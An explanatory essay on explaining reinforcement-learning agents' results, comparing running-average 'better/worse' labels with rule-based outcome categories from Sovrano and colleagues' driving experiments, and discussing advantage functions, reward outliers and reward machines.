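# Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent's results: comparison with its average, and categories or causes of outcomes

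## Rewards, returns and the questions an explanation can answer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. It has produced strong players of Go and Atari video games, and researchers also apply it to driving and robotics. A trained agent usually stores what it has learned in a neural network, so people cannot read it directly. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) give the well-known example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised commentators. The DeepMind researcher David Silver reportedly could not explain the move until he had looked into the program's calculations.

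Explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain the behavior of reinforcement-learning agents. Most of its methods deal with actions, such as why the agent turned left or which part of the screen made it fire. But people may also want to know about the agent's results, such as whether its rewards are good compared with its recent ones, or what caused a particular reward. Answering the first question takes little more than a record of past scores, while answering the second usually takes some knowledge of the task.

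### The terms, in a small driving example

Suppose an agent drives a car around a town. At each time step it receives a description of its situation, called the *state*, which includes the type of road, the speed limit, the car's speed and the roads it has already covered. It then picks an *action*, such as turning right at 30 km/h. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, responds with a new state and a number called the *reward*. The designers award 1 for every new road the car covers legally, 0 for a road it has covered before, and −1 for speeding, which also ends the drive. Each drive is an *episode*.

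The agent's aim is to collect a large *return*, the sum of rewards from some point on, with later rewards usually weighted less. In symbols, the return from time step $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $R$ stands for the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and a car that covers three new roads and then speeds on the fourth. Its return from the start is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 − 0.729, or about 1.98. Counted from the third road, the return of the same drive is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the penalty is now one step away.

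A *policy* gives the probability that the agent will take each action in each state. The *value function* gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows its policy. A *Q-value* is the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. Suppose that on a road past a school, the agent drives slowly with probability 0.9 and fast with probability 0.1. If driving slowly has a Q-value of 2 and driving fast has a Q-value of −1, the value of that state is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7.

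The agent has to estimate these numbers, and a common algorithm, Q-learning, corrects the estimates step by step. If the agent drives slowly past the school, earns 1, and estimates the highest Q-value in the next state at 1.5, then this step gives a new estimate of 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35. The old estimate was 2, so the algorithm moves it a small part of the way towards 2.35.

Some agents also have a *replay buffer*, which stores the state, action, reward and next state from past steps. During training, the agent learns from these stored steps repeatedly.

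A reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour is harder to explain than that of a program that sorts photographs, because the agent acts over time. As Dazeley and colleagues point out, the agent has reached its present state only because of what it did before, and a reward may arrive many actions after the choice that earned it. The car that speeds on the fourth road may have made its mistake on the third, when it turned from a motorway into a school road too fast to slow down in time.

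### Two questions about a reward

For any reward the car receives, we can ask how well the agent is performing with that reward and why the agent achieved it.

Suppose the mean return of the agent's last hundred drives is 1.2. This is a *running average*, which changes as new drives replace old ones. Saying that a drive with a return of 1.98 is better than usual is a *how-well explanation*, and it requires no knowledge of traffic. A *why explanation* of the −1 would be "speeding". This is an *outcome category*, a named type of result, which somebody who knows the traffic rules has to define before it can be used.

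Francesco Sovrano and his collaborators introduced this pair of questions in 2021, in work on training agents to drive under complicated regulations. Sovrano had already grouped experience by its result in *Combining Experience Replay with Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2019), where he trained agents on Atari games in which rewards are rare. He kept separate buffers for stretches of play that contained a positive reward, stretches that led up to one, and stretches likely to lead to unseen states and so perhaps to new rewards. The sorting did not depend on what the games were about. The method seemed to balance exploration and exploitation well in *Montezuma's Revenge*, though Sovrano found that it did not in some other games.

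Sovrano counts the answers as "explanations" under a view taken from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* places this view in ordinary language philosophy, which looks at how people explain things to each other and treats explaining as answering questions to further understanding. For Achinstein, the answer need not name a cause, but it must be more than correct. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, give the example of the question "How are you doing?" Replying "I am fine" answers it but explains nothing. Someone who adds that they had feared a positive COVID-19 test, and that the fear was unfounded, has begun to explain, because they want the listener to understand how they are.

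By this standard, "better than average" on its own looks too much like "I am fine". It may still count as an explanation, because Achinstein allows for elliptical explanations, which leave out whatever a particular listener can fill in. An engineer deciding whether to stop a training run may need only the comparison, but one who wants to know what changed last night learns nothing from it. Similarly, "speeding" is enough for a listener who knows the limits on each road but rather uninformative for one who does not.

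Wesley Salmon was stricter, holding that an explanation must describe the causal mechanism behind an event. The agent's average over past drives did not cause today's reward, so on Salmon's account the how-well statement is a measurement, not an explanation. I think it matters little whether we call it an explanation, as long as nobody mistakes the comparison for a reason.

Sovrano and Vitali tested whether the question-answering view helps people in practice. More than 60 participants used explanations of two systems, a neural network that approves credit and a predictor of heart disease. One version presented all the information in a fixed display, another answered only "how" and "why" questions, and the fullest version also answered "what" and other questions and let users pose their own. Explanations that covered more of the users' questions made users significantly more effective at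 their tasks. The result supports the general approach and suggests that human users need answers to more than "how" and "why" questions. Neither system was a reinforcement-learning agent, so it remains open how the result carries over to rewards.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The category "speeding" explains why the car got −1, because the designers wrote a rule that gives −1 for speeding. Why the agent chose to drive that fast is a separate question, though easily confused with the first, and answering it requires an explanation of the agent's policy.

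Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish more carefully between three things that people who develop, test and deploy agents may want to explain. *Behaviour* is how the agent acts in a given situation. *Outcomes* are the measurable consequences, such as the next state, the immediate reward or the expected return. *Predictions* are estimates of outcomes, made by the agent or by an outside observer.

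Their example is an autonomous vehicle that follows road signs, each showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and the vehicle turns right, so the sign's direction explains the vehicle's behaviour. But the left turn leads to the destination by an equally long route, so the sign does not affect the outcome, which is the distance travelled. Although the vehicle ignores the distances on the signs, an observer can use them to predict how far it still has to go.

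In an example from the philosophy of science, a falling barometer reading is a good sign of a coming storm but does not explain it. Similarly, information may predict an agent's return very well without influencing it. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, often blurred these distinctions and did not explain outcomes.

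How-well explanations are about outcomes, since they compare results the agent has obtained. A learned Q-value is a prediction, and it can be badly wrong. An agent may put the Q-value of driving fast past the school at 3 and then get −1 every time it tries. Showing an engineer the 3 would help explain why the agent chose that speed, but it would be a poor guide to how well the car was doing.

### What "global" means

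In explainable reinforcement learning, global methods usually explain the agent's overall patterns of behaviour, and local methods explain specific decisions. *TREX* (2026) uses the terms this way. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) likewise uses "global" only for accounts of the agent's high-level policy, such as a set of logical rules that describe its strategy, or a policy summary, which is a short selection of its behaviour. The word does not usually refer to an average over a hundred drives, although such an average sounds like a global description of the agent.

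A running average is global only in that it covers many results; it does not describe the agent's strategy. Two cars may both average 1.2 even though one keeps to the ring road and the other takes back streets. The average can also change while the policy stays the same. For example, if the town closes half its roads, the same driving will earn less.

The way researchers classify their methods shows how little of the field concerns results themselves. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers, selected up to 2024, and finds no agreed classification. Some earlier surveys separate local from global explanations, and explanations that come with an interpretable agent from those extracted after training. Others organize them by the parts of the learning problem. Saulières instead classifies methods by what they explain and how. A method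 can explain the agent's policy, a sequence of its interactions with the environment, or a single action.

Reward is not a separate target in this scheme. The closest category to an explanation of how well an agent did is a small group under policies that Saulières calls "inspection". It contains two works that plot measurements of the agent, one of which tracks overall reward during training, while 88 works make the policy readable, for instance as a decision tree. Some methods for sequences come closer to explaining why an agent got its result. One picks out the moments that mattered most in a lost game of Pong, and another compares what the agent did with an alternative, according to the types of reward each would bring. Sequences are the least studied target, with 13 works.

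### Explanations for people and for agents

Nearly all of this research assumes a human listener, but in Sovrano's work on driving the explanation goes to the learning agent. Sovrano (2023), in *How to explain*, treats explanation as something any intelligence may need, "regardless of whether it is human or robotic", and covers explanations of legal texts for people and of complex regulations for reinforcement-learning agents.

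The form of an explanation matters more when the listener may be a machine. Sovrano and Vitali distinguish two forms that dominate the literature. A *rule-based* explanation gives the logic, for example that the speeding penalty applied because the car was doing 45 on a road with a limit of 30. A *case-based* explanation gives examples, such as several recorded steps in which the car sped and received −1, perhaps alongside steps in which it kept to the limit and received 1.

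A person can learn from either the sentence about the limit or the cases, but an agent that trains on stored numerical experience can use only the cases. A program can therefore turn the sentence into cases by checking each step against the traffic rules, labelling the offending steps "speeding", and grouping them in a *cluster*, a set of stored experiences with the same label. The agent then trains on steps drawn from the clusters. Its network need not receive the word "speeding", because the label can affect training just by changing which steps the agent sees again and how often. This differs from Achinstein's account, in which explaining aims at understanding, so "explanation" may be only a metaphor here.

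The two audiences also call for different evidence. To test an explanation meant for an agent, one can train the agent with and without it and compare the returns. Testing an explanation meant for a person requires finding out whether that person understands the agent better, predicts it better or makes better decisions about it. Success with one audience does not establish success with the other. *ERCI* presents a replay method that selects experience using causal inference, and claims both that its explanations match human reasoning and that the agent learns more from the same amount of experience. A learning curve can support the claim about the agent, but it cannot show that anyone understood the explanations.

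## Comparing a result with the agent's running average

The simplest how-well explanation needs only a list of the agent's recent results. Sovrano, Raymond and Prorok (2021) used such a list while training agents to drive in *Explanation-Aware Experience Replay in Rule-Dense Environments*. Their program labels each result "better" or "worse" than the recent average and sorts stored experience into two clusters by label. The agent then trains on steps drawn from both clusters. An engineer watching a training run could read the same labels, but Sovrano and colleagues did not test them on people.

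### How a program assigns the label

The program keeps a sliding window, a list of the most recent $N$ results. When a new result $x_t$ arrives, it computes the mean of the window,

$$m_t = \frac{x_{t-1} + x_{t-2} + \dots + x_{t-N}}{N}$$

and labels the result "better" if $x_t > m_t$ and "worse" otherwise. The new result then enters the window and the oldest one leaves.

Suppose the window holds the returns 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Their mean is 6, so a new return of 7 is "better". Later, the agent has improved and its last five returns are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. Their mean is 12, so another return of 7 is "worse", even if the two drives were identical.

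The label can depend on whether the program adds the new result to the window before or after the comparison, and on how it treats ties. If the 7 enters the first window before the comparison, it pushes out the 2, and the mean rises from 6 to 7. Since 7 is not greater than 7, the label changes to "worse". Sovrano and colleagues do not specify the order or how to label ties. The order hardly matters in a long window, because one result moves the mean very little. Ties matter more, since in some tasks most rewards are exactly 0.

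The paper does not give the length of the window either. The documentation of *XARL*, its accompanying software library, lists windows of 64 episodes for whole drives and 256 batches for shorter pieces of experience. It refers readers to demonstration scripts for the settings of the published experiments.

A longer window gives a steadier average, but the average lags further behind the agent's current performance. If returns rise by 1 with every episode, the mean of the previous 64 is 32.5 below the newest return, while the mean of the previous five is only 3 below it. With the long window, an improving agent's very poor drive could still be labelled "better", because the label would mostly reflect the agent's improvement over the last 64 episodes.

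### Judging a whole drive or a single step

Sovrano and colleagues give an example in which an episode's total reward exceeds the running mean, so the agent is behaving better than average. But they define the clusters by comparing the rewards of *batches*, which are short runs of consecutive steps. In XARL a batch is one step long by default, so the window of 256 batches covers 256 steps.

Comparing whole episodes rather than single steps can change which cluster an experience ends up in. In the earlier example, the car covers three new roads and then speeds on the fourth, earning rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −1, for a total of 2. If recent drives have averaged 1.2, the whole drive is "better", and the speeding goes into the "better" cluster with the other three steps. If we instead compare each step with a mean reward of, say, 0.4, the first three steps are "better" and the speeding is "worse".

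Judging single steps has the opposite problem when a reward arrives late. To reach a new part of town, a car may have to drive along several roads it has already covered. Each of those steps earns 0 and is "worse" than the average of 0.4, although the agent needed them to earn the later rewards. Judging the whole drive would give these steps credit for what followed.

XARL can cluster experience using information about the whole episode. This option is off by default, and the documentation describes it as useful when rewards are sparse, meaning that most steps earn no reward.

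### Why the method is so widely applicable

The main argument for the running average is that you can use it wherever there is a reward. Nobody has to write down the traffic rules, define types of result or look inside the agent's network. Sovrano and colleagues say the comparison "could in theory be used in any environment". They tested it in two simulated driving environments, where agents trained with this label alone mostly did worse than agents trained with outcome categories.

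The calculation is also cheap. The program does not have to add up the window each time, because it can update the mean with

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \frac{x_t - x_{t-N}}{N}$$

The labels don't depend on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies the mean by 100. A fixed pass mark would need resetting for each task. If the town closes half its roads, the average adjusts to the new conditions once the window contains only drives made since the closure.

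### What "better" can hide

This makes the label easy to produce but limits what anyone can learn from it. The cases below are calculations from the rule, not experimental findings.

The label does not show whether the agent is good. An agent whose returns vary evenly around a steady mean will get "better" about half the time, whether that mean is 5 or 500. A more awkward case comes from the agents that played the video game Frogger in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020). The player moves frogs across a road and then a river to reach lilypads. The reward is −1 for each step, normally −200 for each death, −300 for losing the last life, and 5,000 for reaching a lilypad.

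One agent received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river. In 2,000 test games it never died there, but it never got past the first level and lost all three lives in every game. If no frog reaches a lilypad, two such games differ only in how many steps they take. The agent's games lasted 222 steps on average, so a game that ended after 180 steps would have a higher return than its average and be labelled "better", although the frogs had only died sooner.

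The label also doesn't show whether the episode was easy. In GridDrive, one of the two driving environments that Sovrano and colleagues built, each episode starts with random roads and a random type of vehicle, which determine the speed limits. The reward for a new cell of the grid is the agent's speed as a fraction of the maximum. An agent limited to a quarter of the top speed earns 2.5 for ten new cells, even if it drives perfectly. An agent with no such limits can earn 6 by covering just six new cells at full speed. If the running average is 5, the first episode is labelled "worse" and the second "better", even though the agent drove better in the first.

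Skewed rewards cause a different kind of confusion, because people may hear "better than average" as "better than usual". Suppose nine of the last ten results were 0 and one was 10. The mean is 1, so a new result of 0 is "worse", even though 0 is the usual result. If nine results were 10 and one was 0, the mean would be 9, and a new result of 10 would be "better", even though 10 is the usual result. Comparing each result with the median, the middle value of the window, would avoid this, though it would produce many ties.

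When rewards are sparse, a few rare events can determine how all the other steps are labelled. The sparse version of GraphDrive, the second driving environment, gives 1 for reaching a new junction, −1 for speeding or leaving the road, and 0 for driving normally. If a window of 256 steps contains one new junction, two penalties and 253 zeros, the mean is −1/256, or about −0.004, so every step of normal driving counts as "better". If one of the penalties then leaves the window and the car reaches another junction, the mean rises to about +0.004 and normal driving counts as "worse". The agent is driving exactly as before, but nearly all its new experience now goes into the other cluster.

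### Using more than a plain average

Several methods keep the idea of comparing a result with an average but use more information. Sequeira and Gervasio look for *reward outliers*, situations in which an agent's reward is unusually high or low. Their program first computes the agent's average reward for each pair of an observation and an action, such as seeing a log ahead and jumping forward. It then flags the pair if

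$$|\hat{R}(z,a) - \bar{r}| > \lambda\sigma$$

where $\hat{R}(z,a)$ is the average reward for taking action $a$ after observation $z$, $\bar{r}$ is the agent's overall average reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\lambda$ is a threshold that the user chooses. The averages cover the whole recorded history, which can come from training, from testing or from both, so there is no sliding window.

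The threshold leaves most ordinary results unlabelled. The nine zeros and one ten, each treated as a separate pair, have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. The ten is three standard deviations above the mean, and each zero is a third of a standard deviation below it. With a threshold of 2.5, the same test flags the ten and ignores the zeros, which seems fairer than calling nine of the ten results "worse".

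But very large rewards can hide important failures. If 100 steps of Frogger included 97 ordinary moves at −1, one death at −200 and two lilypads at 5,000 each, the mean reward would be about 97 and the standard deviation about 701. Each lilypad would be about seven standard deviations above the mean, but the death would be less than half a standard deviation below it. A threshold of 2.5 standard deviations would therefore flag the lilypads but miss the death.

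With that threshold, Sequeira and Gervasio found nine outliers for their best Frogger agent, seven for an agent that could see cars from too far away, and two for the agent that avoided the river. The number of outliers is evidently a poor measure of skill, since the agent with seven reached level 2.0 on average and the best agent reached 4.6. Sequeira and Gervasio intended this analysis to help people find moments worth looking at, but they left reward outliers out of their user study. They also say that such elements help users interpret an agent's behaviour but are not themselves explanations.

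They apply the same test to Q-values to find *value outliers*. Q-values are the agent's predictions, so an unusually high one may only mean that the agent expects too much. *Explain to Gain* (Quintana-Amate, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) feeds broadly similar statistics, taken from an existing framework for analysing agents, directly into the agent's training.

### Averages for the same situation

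Reward outliers still compare every situation with one overall average. The *advantage function*, a standard part of many reinforcement-learning algorithms, instead uses an average for the state the agent is in:

$$A(s) = R - V(s)$$

Here $R$ is the return the agent obtained from state $s$ onwards, and $V(s)$ is the state's value, the average return the agent can expect from there. The road past the school, for example, had a value of 1.7. If the agent drives slowly and obtains a return of 2, the advantage is 0.3. If it drives fast and obtains −1, the advantage is −2.7. These numbers show how much better or worse each result was than average, which the labels "better" and "worse" leave out. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it makes a larger change when the advantage is further from zero.

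The advantage can also correct for how hard an episode is. In the GridDrive example, suppose the agent usually earns 2 when it starts with low speed limits and 9 when it starts without them. The perfect slow drive has an advantage of 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, while the mediocre fast one has an advantage of 6 − 9 = −3. This reverses the labels the running average gave.

However, the correction depends on a good estimate of $V(s)$, which the agent usually has to learn with a neural network. In GridDrive, the network receives the properties of the vehicle and the neighbouring roads, but not of the whole map. If it estimates the value of the slow start at 4, the perfect drive gets an advantage of −1.5. A running average avoids this error because it uses only results that the agent obtained. Both methods still compare the agent only with itself, so for an agent that nearly always crashes, even a slightly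 less bad crash can have a positive advantage.

A training algorithm can allow for a task's difficulty without learning a value function by having the agent try the same task several times. In group relative policy optimization, a method for training language models, the model writes several answers to one question, a program scores them, and the training algorithm compares each score with the group's mean. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The standard form of the method also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation.

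All eight answers are to the same question, so a hard question does not make a good answer look bad. But if all eight are wrong, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The method also requires repeated attempts from the same starting point. That is easy with a written question, but a driving agent would need the same town and vehicle several times, and GridDrive draws new ones for each episode.

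### Sovrano's earlier replay method

The 2021 paper presents Sovrano's 2019 replay method as a forerunner of its how-well explanations. It describes the method as organizing experience by how good or bad a sequence of steps is compared with average experience, but this description is not quite accurate.

Sovrano used three buffers for important experience, based on positive rewards and the prospect of unseen states rather than on an average. The program chose evenly among the buffers and used novelty to decide which stretches of experience to replay from each.

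Sovrano's program measured novelty with two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict its output. The prediction tends to be poor for game screens that the agent has rarely seen, so a large error indicates a novel state. The program added up these errors over each stretch and replayed the stretches with high totals more often. When the buffer was full, it discarded the least novel stretch. It did not train the predicting network during replay, because repeated practice on rare screens would have made them seem familiar.

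In some cases these buffers would match the running-average label. If only one stretch in a hundred earns a reward of 1, the mean is 0.01, and any stretch that contains the reward is both important by Sovrano's definition and "better". But a stretch that leads up to the reward without containing it earns 0, so its label would be "worse", although Sovrano counted it as important. He also counted stretches likely to lead to unseen states as important, and these may earn nothing.

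Like the later method, the 2019 one was meant to help the agent learn, and Sovrano judged it by the agent's scores. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent did significantly worse when he chose what to replay by the advantage, a comparison with an average, instead of by novelty. It also did worse when he used the game's own rewards or no priorities. In *Solaris*, where rewards are more frequent, the best of the three versions he compared set its priorities by the game's rewards instead of novelty. So the usefulness of comparing rewards for training may depend on how often the agent receives them. These experiments are only indirect evidence about the "better" and "worse" clusters, because ranking experience by its advantage is different from dividing it into two groups.

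## Sorting results into labelled categories

With a running average, speeding past a school and driving off the road look the same, because each earns −1 and lands in the "worse" cluster. To keep them apart, a program has to recognise what kind of event each one was. Sovrano and colleagues call such a program an *explainer* and define it as a function

$$\epsilon : \Omega \to ES$$

where $\Omega$ is the space of possible state transitions (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) and $ES$ is the space of possible explanations. The explainer takes a list of transitions and returns an explanation, which decides the cluster they go into.

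In their hypothetical example of a football game, an explainer could use the rules to produce labels such as "goal", "offside" and "foul", and the replay buffer would then hold one cluster for each label. The explainer could be part of the game, producing a label whenever the game reached a certain state, or a separate program that receives the transitions.

The explainer can take a list of transitions rather than just one, which matters when a result depends on earlier steps. For example, whether a player is offside depends on where they stood when a teammate played the ball, which may be several steps before the referee stops the game. An explainer that received only the last step could not reliably determine whether the player was offside.

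The labels can be numbers instead of words, as long as different explanations get different numbers, but an engineer reading the log would need the words.

### Turning a traffic code into an explainer

A football explainer with three labels is easy to program, but traffic rules are harder because they have many exceptions. For example, a vehicle may not cross the stop line on a red light unless it is an emergency vehicle. Sovrano and colleagues handled such exceptions with a *culture*, a way of writing rules that Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2019) proposed in *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* so that people and artificial agents could settle disputes under the same rules.

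A culture is built on an *argumentation framework*, a set of arguments together with a list of which arguments attack which. An argument is acceptable if other accepted arguments defend it by attacking each of its attackers. Raymond and colleagues write each rule as an argument and each exception or priority as an attack. One of their examples has three arguments: "I have right of way", "I am an ambulance" and "I am a fire rescue truck". If the ambulance argument attacks the fire truck argument, ambulances have priority over fire trucks. Reversing that attack gives fire trucks priority without changing the three arguments.

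The culture always contains the ambulance argument, but only an ambulance should be able to use it. Each argument therefore has a *verifier function*, which checks the facts of the current situation and returns True or False. The claim in dispute, such as "I have right of way", needs no check, so its verifier always returns True. The designer of a culture first pairs each rule with a verifier, then decides which arguments attack which.

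In the original system, two agents in conflict take turns making arguments, each attacking the other's last one, until one agent has no reply. The winning argument then serves as the explanation. The system can also show a losing argument with it, so the loser can see why their own reason was not enough. In one rule set, for example, an agent of rank 4 loses to an agent of rank 2 because the second agent has a task, which overrides rank.

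These explanations were for people and other agents in the dispute. *Explanations for Autonomous Agents* (2022), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, covers both this work and the later use of explanations in training. It concludes that designers should consider how explanations are used as well as how they are generated. In the driving experiments, the learning agent used the explanations.

### A school road, an ambulance and some ice

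The following made-up rule set uses the same kinds of facts as GridDrive: vehicle type, road type, weather and speed.

| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Legal: "This speed is legal." | nothing |
| School: "This is a school road and the vehicle is doing more than 30 km/h." | Legal |
| Emergency: "This is an emergency vehicle." | School |
| Ice: "The road is icy and the vehicle is doing more than 50 km/h." | Legal and Emergency |

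Suppose a private car drives at 45 km/h on a dry school road. The verifiers return True for School and False for Emergency and Ice. School attacks Legal and nothing attacks School, so the speed is illegal. The car gets −1, and the explainer returns "school-road limit".

Suppose an ambulance does the same. Emergency is also true and attacks School, so Legal has no undefeated attacker. The ambulance gets its normal reward, and the explainer can return "emergency exemption". Labels can give reasons for good rewards too, and this one distinguishes the ambulance from a private car that kept to 30.

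If the ambulance drives at 55 km/h on the same road when it is icy, all three conditions are true. Ice defeats Emergency, so the ambulance is no longer exempt from the school-road rule. Its speed is illegal for two reasons, the school-road limit and the ice.

### When several labels apply

In such a case, Sovrano and colleagues store the experience once, in the smallest matching cluster. If the buffer holds 4,000 school-road offences and 150 ice offences, the ambulance's step goes into the ice cluster, which now has 151. They see no need to copy it into each matching cluster, since the clusters are already fairly represented in training. The rule also helps the rarer category, whose few examples the agent might otherwise seldom see.

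This is a strange way to choose a reason to show a person. The ice label is chosen because the buffer happens to contain few ice offences, not because the ice mattered more. The choice can also change with the buffer's contents. If the two clusters held 200 and 201 steps, a run of identical offences would be spread across both. Counting the steps in each cluster could give a badly wrong answer about which rule the agent broke most often, so a log meant for people should keep every label that applied.

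Work on *reward machines* does keep them all. A reward machine is a small diagram of states and arrows that determines the reward from events, including events that have to happen in a certain order. As *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes, a *labelling function* connects the diagram to the environment:

$$\mathcal{L}: S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{AP}}$$

$\mathcal{AP}$ is a chosen set of statements that can be true or false, and $2^{\mathcal{AP}}$ is the set of all its subsets. The function takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns every statement that holds. For the ambulance on the ice, it would return both offences. The drawback for replay is that there are so many possible subsets. Twenty statements have 2²⁰, or just over a million, and if a buffer had a cluster for each, most clusters would be nearly empty.

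### Adding the comparison with the average

An experience can have both an outcome category and a "better" or "worse" label. Sovrano and colleagues combine the two, splitting each category into two clusters, such as "offside, better than average" and "offside, worse than average". This at most doubles the number of clusters.

Splitting a category into better and worse than average doesn't always add information. In GridDrive every speeding offence earns −1, the lowest possible reward, so a single speeding step can never exceed the running mean. If the program compares single steps, the cluster "speeding, better than average" stays empty. The split is more useful for legal driving on a new road, where the reward depends on speed and the two clusters roughly separate fast driving from slow.

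If the comparison covers whole drives instead, "speeding, better than average" would contain offences that ended otherwise successful drives, while "speeding, worse than average" would contain offences from poor ones. An engineer might well want to examine the two groups separately, since a car that covers thirty roads before speeding probably has a different problem from one that speeds on its second road.

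### What somebody has to know and write

Outcome categories, unlike the running average, need someone who understands the task to write the rules, choose how detailed the labels should be, and make the environment or a separate program return a label with each reward.

In a simulator with explicit rules, the extra work may be small. The program that gives −1 for speeding must already compare the car's speed with the limit, so it only has to report which rule applied along with the reward. The work is much greater when there is no rule that anyone can inspect, for example when the reward is a person's rating. Sovrano and colleagues left developing explainers for popular benchmarks to future work.

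On real roads, even the rules can be hard to obtain. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, 2021) reports an interview with a self-driving car engineer who needed to show that the company's cars obeyed the law, but found the law incomplete. Questions such as who is liable in a crash often seemed to be settled only afterwards, and the engineer responded, "Tell me in advance!" The same problem arises for an explainer, because it must attach a label as soon as the reward arrives. If the law leaves a case open, whoever writes the explainer has to decide how to label it.

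The driving environments had three rule sets of increasing complexity.

| Rule set | Road properties | Vehicle properties | Distinct explanations | With "better" and "worse" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 1 | 5 | up to 10 |
| Medium | 5 | 2 | 12 | up to 24 |
| Hard | 9 | 6 | 20 | up to 40 |

Even with the hard rule set, the labels leave out most of the detail. If each of its 15 properties had only two possible values, there would be 32,768 combinations of road and vehicle. The explainer sorts all of them into 20 explanations, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore.

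For Sovrano and colleagues, the right level of detail depends on the question. "Speeding" is enough if we want to know which part of the traffic code the car broke, but not if we want to know which limit it exceeded. The level of detail also affects what the agent learns. If the designers divided offences into four categories but put all successful driving into one, a program that drew equally from the five categories would replay offences 80% of the time, even if they made up only 1% of the agent's experience.

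Sovrano and colleagues warn that too much replay of this kind can stop the agent from maximising its reward, particularly when rewards are very sparse. They suggest adding more positive categories or arranging the categories in a hierarchy. They call this design *explanation engineering* and present it as an alternative to adjusting the rewards. It may be more intuitive, because a designer can think about meanings instead of numbers, but the designer still has considerable influence over what the agent practises.

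### Three readings of "why"

Suppose a private car drives past the school at 45 km/h, gets a reward of −1 and receives the label "school-road limit". Someone who asks why it got −1 could be asking which rule assigned the reward, what event triggered the rule, or why the policy chose that speed.

The label identifies the rule that the environment applied, as long as the explainer and the reward use the same rules. For example, it may show that a vehicle got −1 because it had no exemption and exceeded 30 km/h on a school road. A separate program that infers the reason from outside may give a rule that had nothing to do with the reward.

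The label often also identifies the type of event, but not its details. An engineer who sees "School-road limit" knows that the car was above 30, but not that it was doing 45. Similarly, "foul" does not identify the tackle. A full rule-based explanation would also include the speed, which an engineer can usually recover from the stored transition.

The label does not explain why the policy drove at 45. The explainer uses only states, actions and rewards, and never examines the network that chose the action. Two cars that produce the same transitions therefore get the same label, even if they chose their actions differently. One car's network may not distinguish school roads from city streets. Another car may have picked its speed at random, as agents often do during training to try new actions. A third car's network may recognise the school road but greatly overestimate the return from driving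 fast. An engineer would fix each of these problems differently, and the label does not show which one occurred.

*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) considers an autonomous vehicle that is about to change lanes when another vehicle suddenly tries to merge from the other side. The autonomous vehicle brakes hard and stops, though it could have slowed down smoothly, or kept its speed and expected the other vehicle to yield. It is hard to tell from the braking alone why it stopped instead.

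A culture can explain an agent's actions if the agent uses the culture to decide. In the game that Raymond and colleagues built, two agents on a collision course exchange arguments in the background, and the result determines whether an artificial agent gives way or keeps to its path. The winning argument is therefore part of the reason for the agent's action. In the driving experiments, a neural network chooses the speed, and the culture is used only to judge the result. There, the argument "this is an emergency vehicle" would explain the reward but not the chosen speed.

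The label also leaves out earlier causes. If the decisive mistake was turning off the motorway, that step may itself be labelled "legal". Connecting it to the offence requires a model of how actions lead to later rewards, such as a causal graph.

### Missing, coarse and wrong labels

If nobody writes a rule about passing too close to cyclists, the explainer has no label for it. If the same culture determines the rewards, a car that passes too close gets a normal reward and the label "legal", so nothing in the log looks wrong. But if the reward comes from elsewhere and includes a penalty, the log will contain a −1 with no reason or the wrong one. An explicit "unexplained" label would at least make this gap visible, and an engineer could check how quickly the number of unexplained results was growing.

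A category can also be too broad. Suppose the "speeding" cluster contains 980 offences on motorways and 20 on school roads. If the agent draws 32 steps at random from it, the sample will contain 0.64 school-road offences on average, and about half of such samples will contain none. The agent will still get little practice with school roads, which is the problem sorting was meant to solve. A person who sees only the label "speeding" would also have no reason to suspect that it covers two kinds of offence. Very narrow categories, on the other hand, may each contain too few examples to learn from.

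Labels can also be wrong even when the rules are right. Raymond and colleagues point out that a "demonstrably true" argument may be false, because the term only means that the agent can check the argument against its own knowledge, which may be mistaken. A simulator provides the road type and exact speed, but a real car has to rely on its sensors. *Reward Machines* (2020) assumes that event detectors work perfectly and acknowledges that this is unrealistic in many real problems. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) criticises earlier methods for the same assumption, since limited technology and environmental conditions make robot sensors unreliable.

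The smallest-cluster rule can make such errors worse. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 steps are real ice offences and the detector finds all of them, but also reports an ice offence in 1% of the other steps. That adds 999 false cases, so only about 9% of the ice labels are correct. Many of the false cases will also have a correct label for something more common, but the rule will still put them in the ice cluster as long as it is smaller than the others.

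The effect of labelling errors on the agent depends mostly on whether they are consistent. If a programmer accidentally swapped the names "offside" and "foul" everywhere, the clusters would contain the same steps and training would not change, but a person reading the log would misidentify every offside and foul. Random errors mix different events in one cluster, so they can harm both training and the reader's understanding.

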